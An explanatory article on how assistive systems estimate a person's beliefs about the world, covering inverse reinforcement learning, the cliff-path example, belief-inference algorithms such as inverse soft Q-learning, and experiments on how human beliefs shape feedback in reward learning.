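# Estimating a person's internal model of the world in order to assist them

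## What is a person's internal model, and why would an assistant estimate it?

A person's internal model is their representation of how the world works, what state it is in, and what their observations imply about it. People act on this model, so when it is wrong they do things that look odd to an observer but make sense given what they believe. Researchers in robotics, cognitive science and computational linguistics have therefore proposed that a machine that helps someone should estimate that person's internal model, because otherwise it will misread what the person is trying to do. The machine might be a joystick-controlled robot arm, a question-answering program or a pair of smart glasses.

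A person's model of the world is easy to confuse with the assistant's model of the person, which includes a guess at the person's model of the world. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reserves "mental model" for what is in the human head and "mental world model" for what engineers build to represent it.

### Three ways to be wrong

Reddy's doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), gives the example of a pilot searching for a herd of animals with a camera drone. The pilot has beliefs about what the drone will do when they push the joystick forward, and an estimate of where the drone is and how many animals are nearby. The pilot also has beliefs about how a given scene would look through the camera, and uses them to turn images into that estimate. Any one of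 these three can be wrong while the other two are right.

The first kind of belief is about dynamics, the rules by which actions change the world. People can be wrong about these rules even for something as familiar as a home thermostat. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two folk theories found in interviews with Michigan householders. In the feedback theory, the thermostat switches a constant-speed furnace on and off to hold the temperature on the dial. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the heat come faster. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held the valve theory, which contradicts the engineering. Bill, who held this theory, said that if he felt cold he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of warm air quickly, then turn it down again. With a constant-speed furnace, this doesn't make the room comfortable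 any sooner.

Kempton was reluctant to call the valve theory simply a mistake, because both theories simplify and the valve theory may work well enough in daily life. Bill thought turning the heat up high was slightly sinful, so he sometimes set the dial to the temperature he wanted and waited, as a believer in the feedback theory would. Anyone watching the dial on those days would have wrongly concluded that he held that theory.

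Another part of the internal model is the state belief, which is the probabilities a person gives to the ways the world might be at present. The computer scientist Martha Pollack gives an example in which this belief is wrong. She believes her friend Kathy is in hospital, so she plans to find the hospital's number, call, ask for Kathy's room and ask how she is doing. The plan relies on correct beliefs about how telephones and hospitals work, but Kathy has already gone home.

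The last part is how a person interprets an observation. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that rain will fall on three out of ten days like tomorrow, and about two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common reading was that it would rain for 30% of the time, which makes rain certain. The same forecast can therefore leave one person with a 0.3 probability of rain and another with a probability of 1.

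In a more worrying case from the same study, a psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in ten would have one, but many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

Such a misreading may not change behaviour much. Gigerenzer's team also asked people at what probability of rain they would take an umbrella on an hour-long errand. Those who read the forecast as meteorologists do said 55.9% on average, and those who thought the figure meant the share of the time it would rain said 53.5%. An assistant that could see only who carried an umbrella would therefore learn almost nothing about how people read forecasts.

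### The cliff path

The terms are easier to define with a small example. A walker is going to a village and can take a short path along a cliff edge or a long path inland. The short path has a penalty of 4 for time and effort, the long path has a penalty of 8, and a fall from the cliff adds 100. If she thinks the chance of falling on the short path is p, she expects that path to have a total penalty of 4 + 100p. She takes the long path when this is more than 8, which happens when p exceeds 0.04. In fact, the ground is dry and the true chance of falling is 0.

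A walker who puts p at 0.10 therefore expects the short path to have a cost of 14. Her goal and arithmetic are sound, but she goes inland at a cost of 8 when the short path would have had a cost of 4.

Her estimate of 0.10 could come from any part of her internal model. She might believe she has a one-in-five chance of slipping on wet rock and no chance on dry rock, and think the rock is equally likely to be wet or dry. She might know the rock is dry but believe that this kind of rock is slippery even when dry. Or she might have seen that the rock is dark and mistaken the colour for wetness.

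The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which describes a choice problem by its possible situations, the actions available in each, and the results of those actions.

| Term | Meaning | On the cliff path |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The facts about the situation that bear on what happens next | Where the walker is; whether the rock is wet |
| Action, a | Something the person can do in that state | Take the short path; take the long path |
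| Dynamics, T(s′\|s,a) | The chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s | The chance of ending up at the foot of the cliff after taking the short path |
| Reward, R | A number for how good an outcome is to the person; the formal stand-in for their goals | −4, −8 and −100 |
| Policy, π(a\|s) | A rule giving the probability of each action in each state; what an observer can see of a person | How often she goes inland |

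People do not pick the better option every time, so most of this work assumes softmax choice: better-looking actions are chosen more often, in proportion to the exponential of their expected value. Write Q(s,a) for the value the person expects from action a in state s. Then

π(a|s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and β sets how reliably the person goes for the better one. At β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows the best action wins almost always. Take β = 1. A walker who believes p = 0 goes inland about 2% of the time. At p = 0.04 the two paths look equally good and she splits evenly between them. At p = 0.10 she goes inland more than 99% of the time.

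The expected value Q depends on the dynamics:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′)].

The value of an action is the average, over every state s′ that might follow, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value V of continuing from s′, weighted by how likely each state is. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The walker's problem ends after one choice, so her values are −4 − 100p for the short path and −8 for the long one.

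The T in that formula has to be the walker's own, because she acts on what she expects to happen. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard family of methods for inferring a reward from observed behaviour, searches for the R that would have made the observed actions likely. This calculation also needs a T, and Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that earlier work used the world's true dynamics.

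On the cliff path, this means setting p to 0. The walker's inland route then takes twice the effort for no benefit. One trip inland, at a probability of 2%, could be a mistake, but ten in a row cannot, so the method can only adjust her reward. If it assumes she likes the inland scenery and gives that a value of 10, her choices have exactly the same probabilities as they did when she feared falling with p = 0.10. The path she takes therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

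### Where the idea came from

The idea that people carry a working model of the world in their heads is older than computer science. The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave it its best-known form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He proposed that an organism has a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which it can use to try out alternatives before risking them in the world. He compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls as the tide does. He added that any such model is bound to be wrong somewhere, because it will have properties that the real process lacks or lack some that the real process has.

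Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and use them to predict behaviour, and made it a subject of experiment. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas, then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on a problem that required lifting cement blocks out of a box.

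Premack and Woodruff acknowledged that this result could not settle what Sarah was doing. One rival explanation was what they called empathy, in which she grasps what the man wants and then picks what she would do in his place. They described this as a theory of mind restricted to purpose, with no inference about what the other knows. This description also fits standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person wants but assumes the person has the same information as the algorithm.

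Pollack found the same pattern in the question-answering programs of the 1980s. Those programs inferred a user's plan from a single set of rules linking actions to their effects, and treated the rules as the beliefs of both parties. *A Model of Plan Inference* gives the example of a user who wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set its permissions to faculty-read only. Tom is the system manager, and file permissions do not apply to him. A program that assumes the user's beliefs match its own rules will have difficulty connecting the request to the goal, because the setting will not keep Tom out. If the program allows for the user's false belief that the setting will work, it can interpret the request and supply the command along with a warning that Tom will still be able to read the file. Pollack built this distinction between the user's beliefs and the system's into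 SPIRIT, a small demonstration system that answered questions about computer mail.

The probabilistic version came from cognitive science. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) assumed that people plan more or less rationally given their goals and beliefs, and used Bayes' rule to infer mental states from actions. In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and either judged where the figures were heading or predicted what they would do next. Their models predicted these judgements well but inferred only goals. Baker and colleagues assumed that each figure could see the whole maze, so its beliefs matched the facts, and left a formal treatment of agents with limited or mistaken knowledge to later work.

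By 2013, engineers had a practical reason to estimate internal models. *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013) studied control of a brain-machine interface, a device that turns neural activity into movement. Because feedback arrives late, the subject has to predict the device's current state, and misunderstanding how the device responds makes that prediction wrong. Using recordings in which the goals were known, Golub and colleagues recovered an internal model that differed from the device's true dynamics and explained the neural signals significantly better than the true dynamics did.

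### Model first, then goal, then help

Reddy, Dragan and Levine turned this into a design for an assistant. It first estimates what the person believes about the dynamics, from tasks where the goal is already known. With that estimate in hand it infers what the person wants on a new task, and only then does it step in. (How an algorithm recovers such beliefs from actions is a subject of its own.)

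Suppose the assistant has watched the walker on earlier errands whose destination it knew, and has seen her go out of her way to stay far from every cliff edge. It concludes that she estimates the danger at about 0.10. Today it does not know where she is going. When she turns inland, it can attribute the detour to the cliff, keep the village on its list of likely destinations, and tell her that the rock is dry. Her preference for the inland path was an instrumental goal, which she held only because she believed the path would spare her the danger, so it should disappear once she stops believing that. If she had preferred the path because she loved the scenery for its own sake, learning that the rock was dry would not have changed her preference.

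The design rests on a large assumption, that people act nearly optimally given their own internal model. Reddy and colleagues offer it as an alternative to treating every strange action as random noise or as the product of some bias known in advance. In the thesis, Reddy argues that no one could write down a model containing all the human biases, since cognitive scientists are still cataloguing them, and that it is better to attribute systematic errors to the person's beliefs and estimate those beliefs. But people also fail because they move too slowly or cannot plan far enough ahead, and a method that looks only for false beliefs may infer beliefs they don't hold. Another chapter of the thesis tunes the assistance directly from users' feedback, with as few assumptions as possible about why they err.

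Later work extends the proposal beyond joysticks. In *Embodied AI Agents*, a Meta research programme for avatars, wearable devices and robots, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) argue that such agents need to learn people's mental states, including their beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions, in order to assist them better. For example, an agent could notice that someone is wrong about where an object is and predict what that person will do next. Liu and colleagues' review gives a household example, in which the user of a service robot wrongly believes that a cup is in the drawer. A robot that recognises the mistake can fetch the cup from where it really is, while one that doesn't may do as it was asked and open an empty drawer.

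## What goes wrong when an assistant assumes the person shares its model?

An assistant that assumes the walker knows the rock is dry will mistake her fear of falling for a love of inland scenery. This mistake does no harm while she keeps making the same trip, but it causes problems when the assistant applies the inferred preference elsewhere.

Suppose she later sends a delivery robot to a different village, where the route has no cliff. The short road has a penalty of 4. The long road has a penalty of 8 but runs through pleasant scenery. The assistant has inferred that she values scenery at 10, so it scores the long road at 2 and the short one at −4, and sends the robot the long way. She would have chosen the short road, since she never cared about the scenery. The preference the assistant invents depends on the terms in its reward formula. If the formula has a term for distance and none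 for scenery, the assistant will conclude that she likes long walks. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the assistant treats every further detour as more evidence of the preference it invented.

An assistant that wrongly assumes a person shares its model sometimes infers the opposite of what the person prefers, as Gong and Zhang showed in 2020 when they introduced a method for estimating beliefs and rewards together. Reddy and colleagues found in simulations of misguided demonstrations that the inferred reward improves when the algorithm learns the demonstrator's own model of the dynamics.

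When an assistant doesn't know that a person is making a mistake, this can do more damage than the mistake itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compare algorithms that knew which kind of irrationality they were observing with algorithms that always assumed softmax choice. The wrong assumption hurt reward inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead for them to consider. An algorithm that assumes softmax choice infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

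### The trial with Elfie

All of this assumes that people's feedback depends on what they believe about the dynamics. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption in a randomized trial with 211 people, reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. Participants helped plan routes for Elfie the Elf, who has to cross a 6-by-12 grid of tiles to reach a cookie without falling into any holes. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, because watching her slip or stay upright could have changed their beliefs partway through.

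The researchers worked out the best routes for two kinds of ground, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 100 for a fall. On stable ground Elfie never slipped, so she could safely walk along the edge of a hole. On slippery ground, she had a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole when she stepped on a tile next to it. Each such step had an expected penalty of about 33 from falls, enough to justify a long detour.

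The researchers showed each participant pictures of dry grass and of ice, then randomly assigned them maps in one of these settings. As a baseline, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip and drew some routes. They then received one of two instructions, chosen at random. One began "Relax: Stable Ground!" and described cliff edges as completely safe. The other began "BE CAREFUL!" and described very slippery tiles sloping towards the cliffs. To measure understanding, the researchers then asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge.

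Participants then gave feedback in three games, played in random order with five scored rounds each. In one, they chose the better of two routes. In another, they corrected a proposed route by dragging points on it. In the third, a version of an off switch, they placed up to five obstacles to interrupt a plan and make Elfie find another way from that point. The researchers scored the resulting routes by how closely they resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

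| Effect, in standard deviations | Grassy setting | Icy setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safe instruction, compared with danger instruction, on slip rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Slip rating on feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect of instruction on feedback, through slip rating | −0.593 (95% interval −0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Remaining direct effect of instruction on feedback | −0.475 | −0.662 |

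The indirect effect is the product of the first two rows. In the grassy setting, the safe instruction made people think a slip was less likely, and this change in belief moved their feedback about 0.6 standard deviations towards the short routes along the edge. In the icy setting, the shift was about a third of a standard deviation. Both intervals exclude zero, but the difference between the settings could be due to chance. People with the same goal and the same kinds of map gave different feedback because they believed different things about the ground. An algorithm that assumed they all knew the true dynamics would have inferred that they had different preferences.

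The slip rating mediated only part of the instruction's effect on feedback, a little over half of the total effect in the grassy setting and about a third in the icy one. Some of the rest may be compliance, if participants drew wide routes because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, but "BE CAREFUL!" is still a command. A single five-point question may also measure belief poorly, in which case belief explains part of the remaining effect too. The researchers also suggest that planning on dangerous ground may have felt harder.

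The link between belief and feedback has a further weakness. The researchers could randomize the instructions but not the beliefs, so the link is a correlation, adjusted for each person's baseline answers. A cautious person might both give high slip ratings and prefer wide routes.

The effect did not differ significantly between the three games. This gives little reason to expect that switching from comparisons to corrections would solve the problem, though it doesn't prove that the effect was equal in all three. Letting people watch the agent might help, but someone who is afraid of the edge may never let the agent go near it, and so never find out that it is safe.

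The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, nearly all were from Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. The instructions were much blunter than most of the ways people come to misunderstand things. The researchers did not run a reward-learning algorithm on the feedback, so we can't tell from the trial how wrong the inferred reward would have been. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, cites related evidence from other laboratory experiments that people's suboptimal choices stem from beliefs that depart from Bayes' rule.

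### Beliefs about the machine's abilities

People who train a machine also have beliefs about how capable it is. These beliefs matter in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of behaviour and an algorithm trains the machine to do what they prefer. Suppose a labeler compares a car driving along a cliff edge with one taking a longer road inland. The cliff route is better for a skilful driver, so a labeler who believes the car is skilful may prefer it. If the trained car turns out to be clumsy, it may drive off the cliff.

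*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that labelers judge an action by how well things would go if the machine then behaved as they expect it to. Earlier models assumed that labelers judge by the rewards they see, or by what a perfect agent could achieve. To test whether expectations matter, the researchers assigned 259 people to three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

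After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. The groups differed (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither video group differed significantly from the control group.

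The researchers also asked the two video groups which skills the car needed to learn, because a crash video might simply remind people that roads are dangerous. People who had seen the crash gave answers that showed less confidence in the car. But the researchers excluded more than 40% of the people they recruited and analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, so this evidence is weaker than the Elfie trial's.

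They also ran a simulation in a small grid with cliffs, using agents that made a fixed share of their moves at random. When the agent made no random moves, labelers who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while labelers who thought half its moves would be random produced 3.47. When half its moves were random, labelers who knew this produced −7.36, and labelers who expected no random moves produced −8.45. But when 10% of its moves were random, labelers who expected none did better than those who knew the true rate, producing 3.11 compared with 1.47.

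Dandekar and colleagues proved that, in a simple case with noiseless preferences and a separate choice stored for each state, the loss in return is at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest gap between the value a labeler gives an action and the value they would give it under the ideal belief about the agent. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a δ of 1 reduces the return by at most 10.

### How far can the inferred reward be wrong?

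An assistant that is nearly right about a person's beliefs may also be nearly right about their reward, depending on which rewards are possible and how one measures the error.

The most pessimistic results come from two papers by Skalse and Abate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under the standard models of behaviour, an algorithm with the wrong dynamics cannot guarantee a reward with the same best policies as the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even nearly correct dynamics do not guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022. It uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are roughly unrelated. However small the error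 in the dynamics, an algorithm cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

In the cliff path example, the walker gives −4 to a safe trip along the cliff and −104 to a trip that ends in a fall, so the short path has an expected value of −14 when she puts the chance of a fall at 0.10. Another person might dislike the short path itself and give it −14 whether or not they fall. If both believe the chance of a fall is 0.10, they behave the same way. If both learn that the rock is dry, the walker switches to the short path and the other person still goes inland. An assistant that wrongly assumes the walker already knows the rock is dry will infer that she has the other person's reward.

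Small errors can have the same effect, but only with strange rewards. Suppose someone values a safe trip at +86 and a fall at −914. At a 0.10 chance of falling, they also expect −14 from the short path and go inland. At 0.09, they expect −4 and take the short path. Few people have preferences like this, but a single case breaks a guarantee that must cover every possible reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such rewards might restore a guarantee, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too. They also point out that a wrong β in the softmax formula doesn't cause this problem.

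A more hopeful result comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too constructed cases in which a tiny error in the model of the person produces a huge error in the reward, but argued that such cases are unlikely in practice. Under an extra condition they proved that

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of KL(π\*‖π̃).

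The left side is the squared error in the reward's parameters, where θ\* is the true set and θ̃ is the inferred one. KL is a standard measure of how badly the assumed policy π̃ predicts the person's real policy π\*. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that once an action starts to become less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems. In the researchers' experiments, including those with real people's demonstrations in the Lunar Lander game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

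Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can have almost identical parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also say the assumption that one reward fits the data best fails in most real cases. Hong and colleagues' bound also depends on errors in predicted behaviour, which can be large even when the error in belief is modest. On the cliff path, an assistant that is wrong by 0.10 about the walker's estimate of the danger expects her almost never to go inland, when she almost always does. The bound then allows a large error in the reward.

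Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, measured the harm by lost performance instead. They proved that the loss is at most

γ·R_max/(1 − γ)² × d,

where R_max is the size of the largest reward and d is the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities in the two sets of dynamics. The loss therefore shrinks in proportion to the mismatch, but the multiplier is large. If γ is 0.9 and the chance of one outcome differs by 0.10, d is 0.2 and the bound is 18 times R_max, when the worst conceivable loss is 20 times R_max. The bound also covers a different situation from the walker's. Viano and colleagues consider an expert who acts in one environment and a learner who acts in another, such as two cars that handle differently, and the expert has no false beliefs.

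*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory with a guarantee for experts whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one. Apart from the usual estimation error, the learned reward does as well in a new environment as the expert's own slightly mistaken reward. That would cover a person with a slight misconception about the goal, but it doesn't settle the walker's case, because the walker's fear looks like a scenery bonus of 10, which is larger than either path's penalty.

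Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study errors in a learner's model when the learner cannot observe the full state, which might include a user's beliefs and goals. They separate the sampling error caused by too few human comparisons from the modelling error caused by the inexact model. Collecting more comparisons reduces the sampling error, but the bound on the modelling error falls only if the model improves.

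## How can beliefs about how the world works be recovered from actions?

An assistant can't learn a person's beliefs about the dynamics the way engineers usually learn the dynamics themselves. Engineers collect records of a state, an action and the state that followed, then fit a function that predicts the following state from the other two. In the records of the walker's errands, she sets off inland and arrives at the village. If she ever tried the cliff path, she arrived that way too, because the rock is dry. A model fitted to these records would estimate the chance of falling as 0, or give no estimate if she has always avoided the cliff. Her own estimate of 0.10 doesn't appear in the records, because the fall she feared never happened.

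But her estimate does affect which path she takes. Reddy and colleagues therefore use only the pairs of states and actions, not the outcomes. If the assistant knows what she was trying to achieve, each action is evidence of what she expected it to do.

### Choosing from a list of beliefs

The simplest way to use this evidence is to list some beliefs the person might hold and check which of them best predicts what the person did. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, applied this to students, whose teachers often spot a misconception by watching how they go about a task. Each possible misconception is a candidate set of dynamics T, and Bayes' rule gives its probability:

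p(T | actions, states) ∝ p(actions | states, T, R, γ) · p(T).

The last factor is the prior, which can reflect how common a misconception is. The factor before it is the probability of the observed actions under softmax choice, with action values computed as if T were true. This method requires knowing the reward R.

Suppose an assistant considers three estimates the walker might have of the danger, and initially treats them as equally likely. Her trips inland change the probabilities as follows.

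| Her estimate of the chance of falling | At the start | After one trip inland | After three trips inland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.04 | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 66% | 89% |

Further trips on this errand would rule out the low estimates, but they wouldn't show how high her estimate is, because a walker who put the danger at 0.50 would also go inland almost every time. An errand with a longer detour would help. If the inland path had a penalty of 24, a walker with an estimate of 0.10 would take the cliff path, where she expects a penalty of 14. A walker with an estimate of 0.50 would expect a penalty of 54 there and would still go inland.

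Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, turns this into a method for designing games. The method predicts how much a game will reveal about its players' beliefs before anyone plays it. In a concept-learning game, the predictions correlated with how much players' actions actually revealed, and the best designs revealed up to twice as much as an uninformed design.

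Rafferty and colleagues checked the model's inferences against people's stated beliefs by asking 25 participants to fly a spaceship by pressing buttons. Each button either usually moved the ship in one direction or moved it at random. Participants alternated between trying out buttons and entering a series of presses to take the ship to a given place, and they could use drop-down menus to record what they thought each button did. For the buttons that participants used, the most probable belief under the model matched the stated belief in 73% of flight plans. When the presses fitted several beliefs equally well, the model tended to spread its probability over all of them. The later journal article, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), reports accuracy comparable to human observers', so some misses probably come from presses that nobody could have interpreted.

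Rafferty and colleagues also applied the method to 127 students who had played a game about cell biology, in which players keep a microbe alive by buying suitable numbers of mitochondria and chloroplasts. The method estimated which numbers each student thought were best, and these estimates predicted the students' scores on a later test. Average ability was highest among those who favoured moderate numbers. This is weaker evidence than the spaceship results, since a test score doesn't show what a student believed while playing.

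The method can only find a belief that someone has put on the list. A list is reasonable for a spaceship with a few buttons, but a belief about how strongly a vehicle responds to a joystick could take any value in a continuous range.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues replaced the list with an adjustable model of the dynamics, and called their algorithm inverse soft Q-learning. It starts from n training tasks, each with a known reward Rᵢ. Each task has its own action values Qᵢ, because the value of an action depends on the destination. All the tasks share one set of believed dynamics T, because what the walker believes about the rock doesn't depend on where she is going.

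The first equation is softmax choice, which turns the action values Qᵢ into πᵢ(a|s), the probability of each action. Here β is 1, so the size of the rewards determines how reliably the person picks the better action. The second equation links action values to beliefs. It is called the soft Bellman equation:

Qᵢ(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) · [Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γ·Vᵢ(s′)], where Vᵢ(s) = log Σ exp(Qᵢ(s,a)).

This is the usual formula for expected value, with the person's own beliefs as T. "Soft" refers to V, which is slightly higher than the value of the best action. If the walker puts the danger at 0.04, both paths are worth −8 to her, and the position where she chooses between them is worth −7.31.

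*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares two interpretations of the extra 0.69. Economists assume that people always take the action that is best for them, but for reasons an observer can only partly see. The walker might have a sore knee one day and company on the cliff path the next, so having two nearly equal options is worth more to her than having only one. Machine-learning researchers usually get the same formulas by adding a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward. Under the economists' interpretation, a single odd choice may have a good reason unrelated to the person's beliefs about the dynamics.

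The algorithm then looks for the T and the Qᵢ that make the observed actions as probable as possible while satisfying the soft Bellman equation:

minimise Σᵢ Σ −log πᵢ(a|s), subject to δᵢ(s,a) = 0 for every task, state and action.

The inner sum runs over the state–action pairs in the demonstrations of task i. The Bellman error δᵢ(s,a) is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. If the values didn't have to satisfy this equation, the algorithm could give high values to whatever the person did and learn nothing about T. The equation and the known rewards together fix the value of the walker's inland path at −8 and of her cliff path at −4 − 100p, where p is the chance she assigns to falling. The algorithm can then make her inland trips more probable only by raising p.

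Satisfying the equation exactly is difficult in large problems, so Reddy and colleagues charge for violating it instead:

cost = Σᵢ Σ −log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) · Σᵢ Σ δᵢ(s,a)².

The second part adds up the squared Bellman errors over all states and actions. Suppose the algorithm values the cliff path at −14 but has p at 0.05, which implies a value of −9. The Bellman error is −5, and the algorithm can reduce it by raising p or by raising the value of the path. The algorithm adjusts the action values and the dynamics together in small steps, so it doesn't have to solve every task again for each guess at T. The constant ρ sets the weight given to the squared errors. Reddy and colleagues used 0.002 in one simulation and 2 in another, which suggests that ρ needs tuning for each problem.

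When positions and speeds vary continuously, the algorithm can't check the equation in every state, so it checks a sample of states and actions collected by acting at random in the real environment. To avoid averaging over endless possible next states, Reddy and colleagues made the believed dynamics deterministic, so each action leads to exactly one next state. They mention averaging over sampled next states as another option. A deterministic model cannot represent the walker's belief that she has a one-in-ten chance of falling.

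### Why one task is not enough

If the assistant has seen the walker make only one kind of errand, and she went inland every time, a higher p always makes her trips more probable, so the best-fitting belief is that the cliff path means certain death. Reddy and colleagues describe a similar failure in navigation tasks. With a single target, the algorithm can explain a person's behaviour with dynamics in which every action leads to the target.

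Taken literally, that model would make all actions equally attractive, so it would predict random key presses. In a more troublesome version, whichever key the person pressed in a square leads straight to the target, and the other keys don't. This version fits the observed presses very well but is useless for predicting anything else.

Many models of a person's beliefs can explain their actions on a single task, but observing them on more tasks rules out most of these models. In a grid with 49 possible targets and four keys, a person standing in one square will use the same key for about a dozen targets. The key cannot lead straight to all of them with certainty, but a belief that it moves one square up explains why the person uses it for each one.

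Reddy and colleagues also tried a prior, which assumes that the person intends some real action but presses the wrong key for it:

T(s′|s,a) = Σ T_real(s′|s,a_int) · f(a_int|s,a).

Here a is the key the person pressed, a_int is the action they would have taken if they had understood the real dynamics, and f is the probability of each intended action given that key. The algorithm learns f rather than T directly. On a 7-by-7 grid with four keys, a full table for T has 9,604 entries, while a table for f has 784.

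The saving comes from assuming that people expect only outcomes that some real action could produce. This assumption fits someone who has mixed up the controls, but it doesn't fit the walker, because no action on dry rock leads to a fall and the prior therefore assigns zero probability to her expecting one.

### Tests on simulated users

The first simulation used the 7-by-7 grid, and any of the 49 squares could be the target. The simulated users received a large bonus for reaching the target and a large penalty for leaving the grid. One user had the four controls mixed up in the same way everywhere, so that "left" might always mean down. Another had them mixed up differently in different squares. Reddy and colleagues collected 1,000 demonstrations for each training task and measured how well the learned model predicted the next state the user expected.

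The predictions became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew. The consistent mix-up was much easier to learn than the one that varied between squares. The prior on intended actions helped with the consistent mix-up but had an uneven effect on the varying one.

In the second simulation, a user steered a point across a square towards a target with four arrow keys. The real point had inertia, so each press changed its velocity and it kept drifting afterwards. The user believed that each press moved the point directly and that no velocity carried over, an error that Reddy and colleagues based on research into people's intuitions about projectiles. This user swung back and forth around the target or left the square altogether. For horizontal movement, the model was

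x′ = x + a₁₃·v + b₁₁·u,
v′ = a₃₃·v + b₃₁·u,

where x is position, v is velocity, u is the key press, and a prime marks the next moment. In reality b₁₁ was 0 and the other three coefficients were 1. The algorithm recovered the user's version, with b₁₁ at 1 and both a₃₃ and b₃₁ at 0. It left a₁₃ at 1, where the user agreed with reality, and found the matching values for vertical movement.

These simulations show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. The users chose nearly optimally given their false beliefs, as the algorithm assumes people do, and the point-mass user supplied 49,000 demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues also tried the algorithm with 12 people playing the Lunar Lander game. The dynamics it inferred explained the players' actions better than the real dynamics did, but the researchers didn't know the players' true beliefs, so they could not check the answer directly.

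### Learning the goal at the same time

The two-stage method learns beliefs on tasks with known rewards before it infers any new reward. A more ambitious method would learn both from the same behaviour. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out a problem with three unknowns: the reward, the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. Apart from the starting state, the probability of a recorded journey is the product, over its steps, of

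π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a).

The first factor depends on the reward and the agent's beliefs, and the second depends on the real dynamics P, so the formula can describe an agent who is wrong about how the world works.

Herman and colleagues wanted to learn more from a small number of expert demonstrations, so they assumed that the expert knew the real dynamics. Their experiments therefore didn't test whether the method could recover mistaken beliefs. The simulated expert crossed a map based on a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. An expert who goes around the forest gives some evidence that moving through it is unreliable, even if no demonstration enters it. The algorithm used this evidence to fit 45 dynamics parameters along with the reward. It needed far fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods, and what it learned transferred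 better to a second map.

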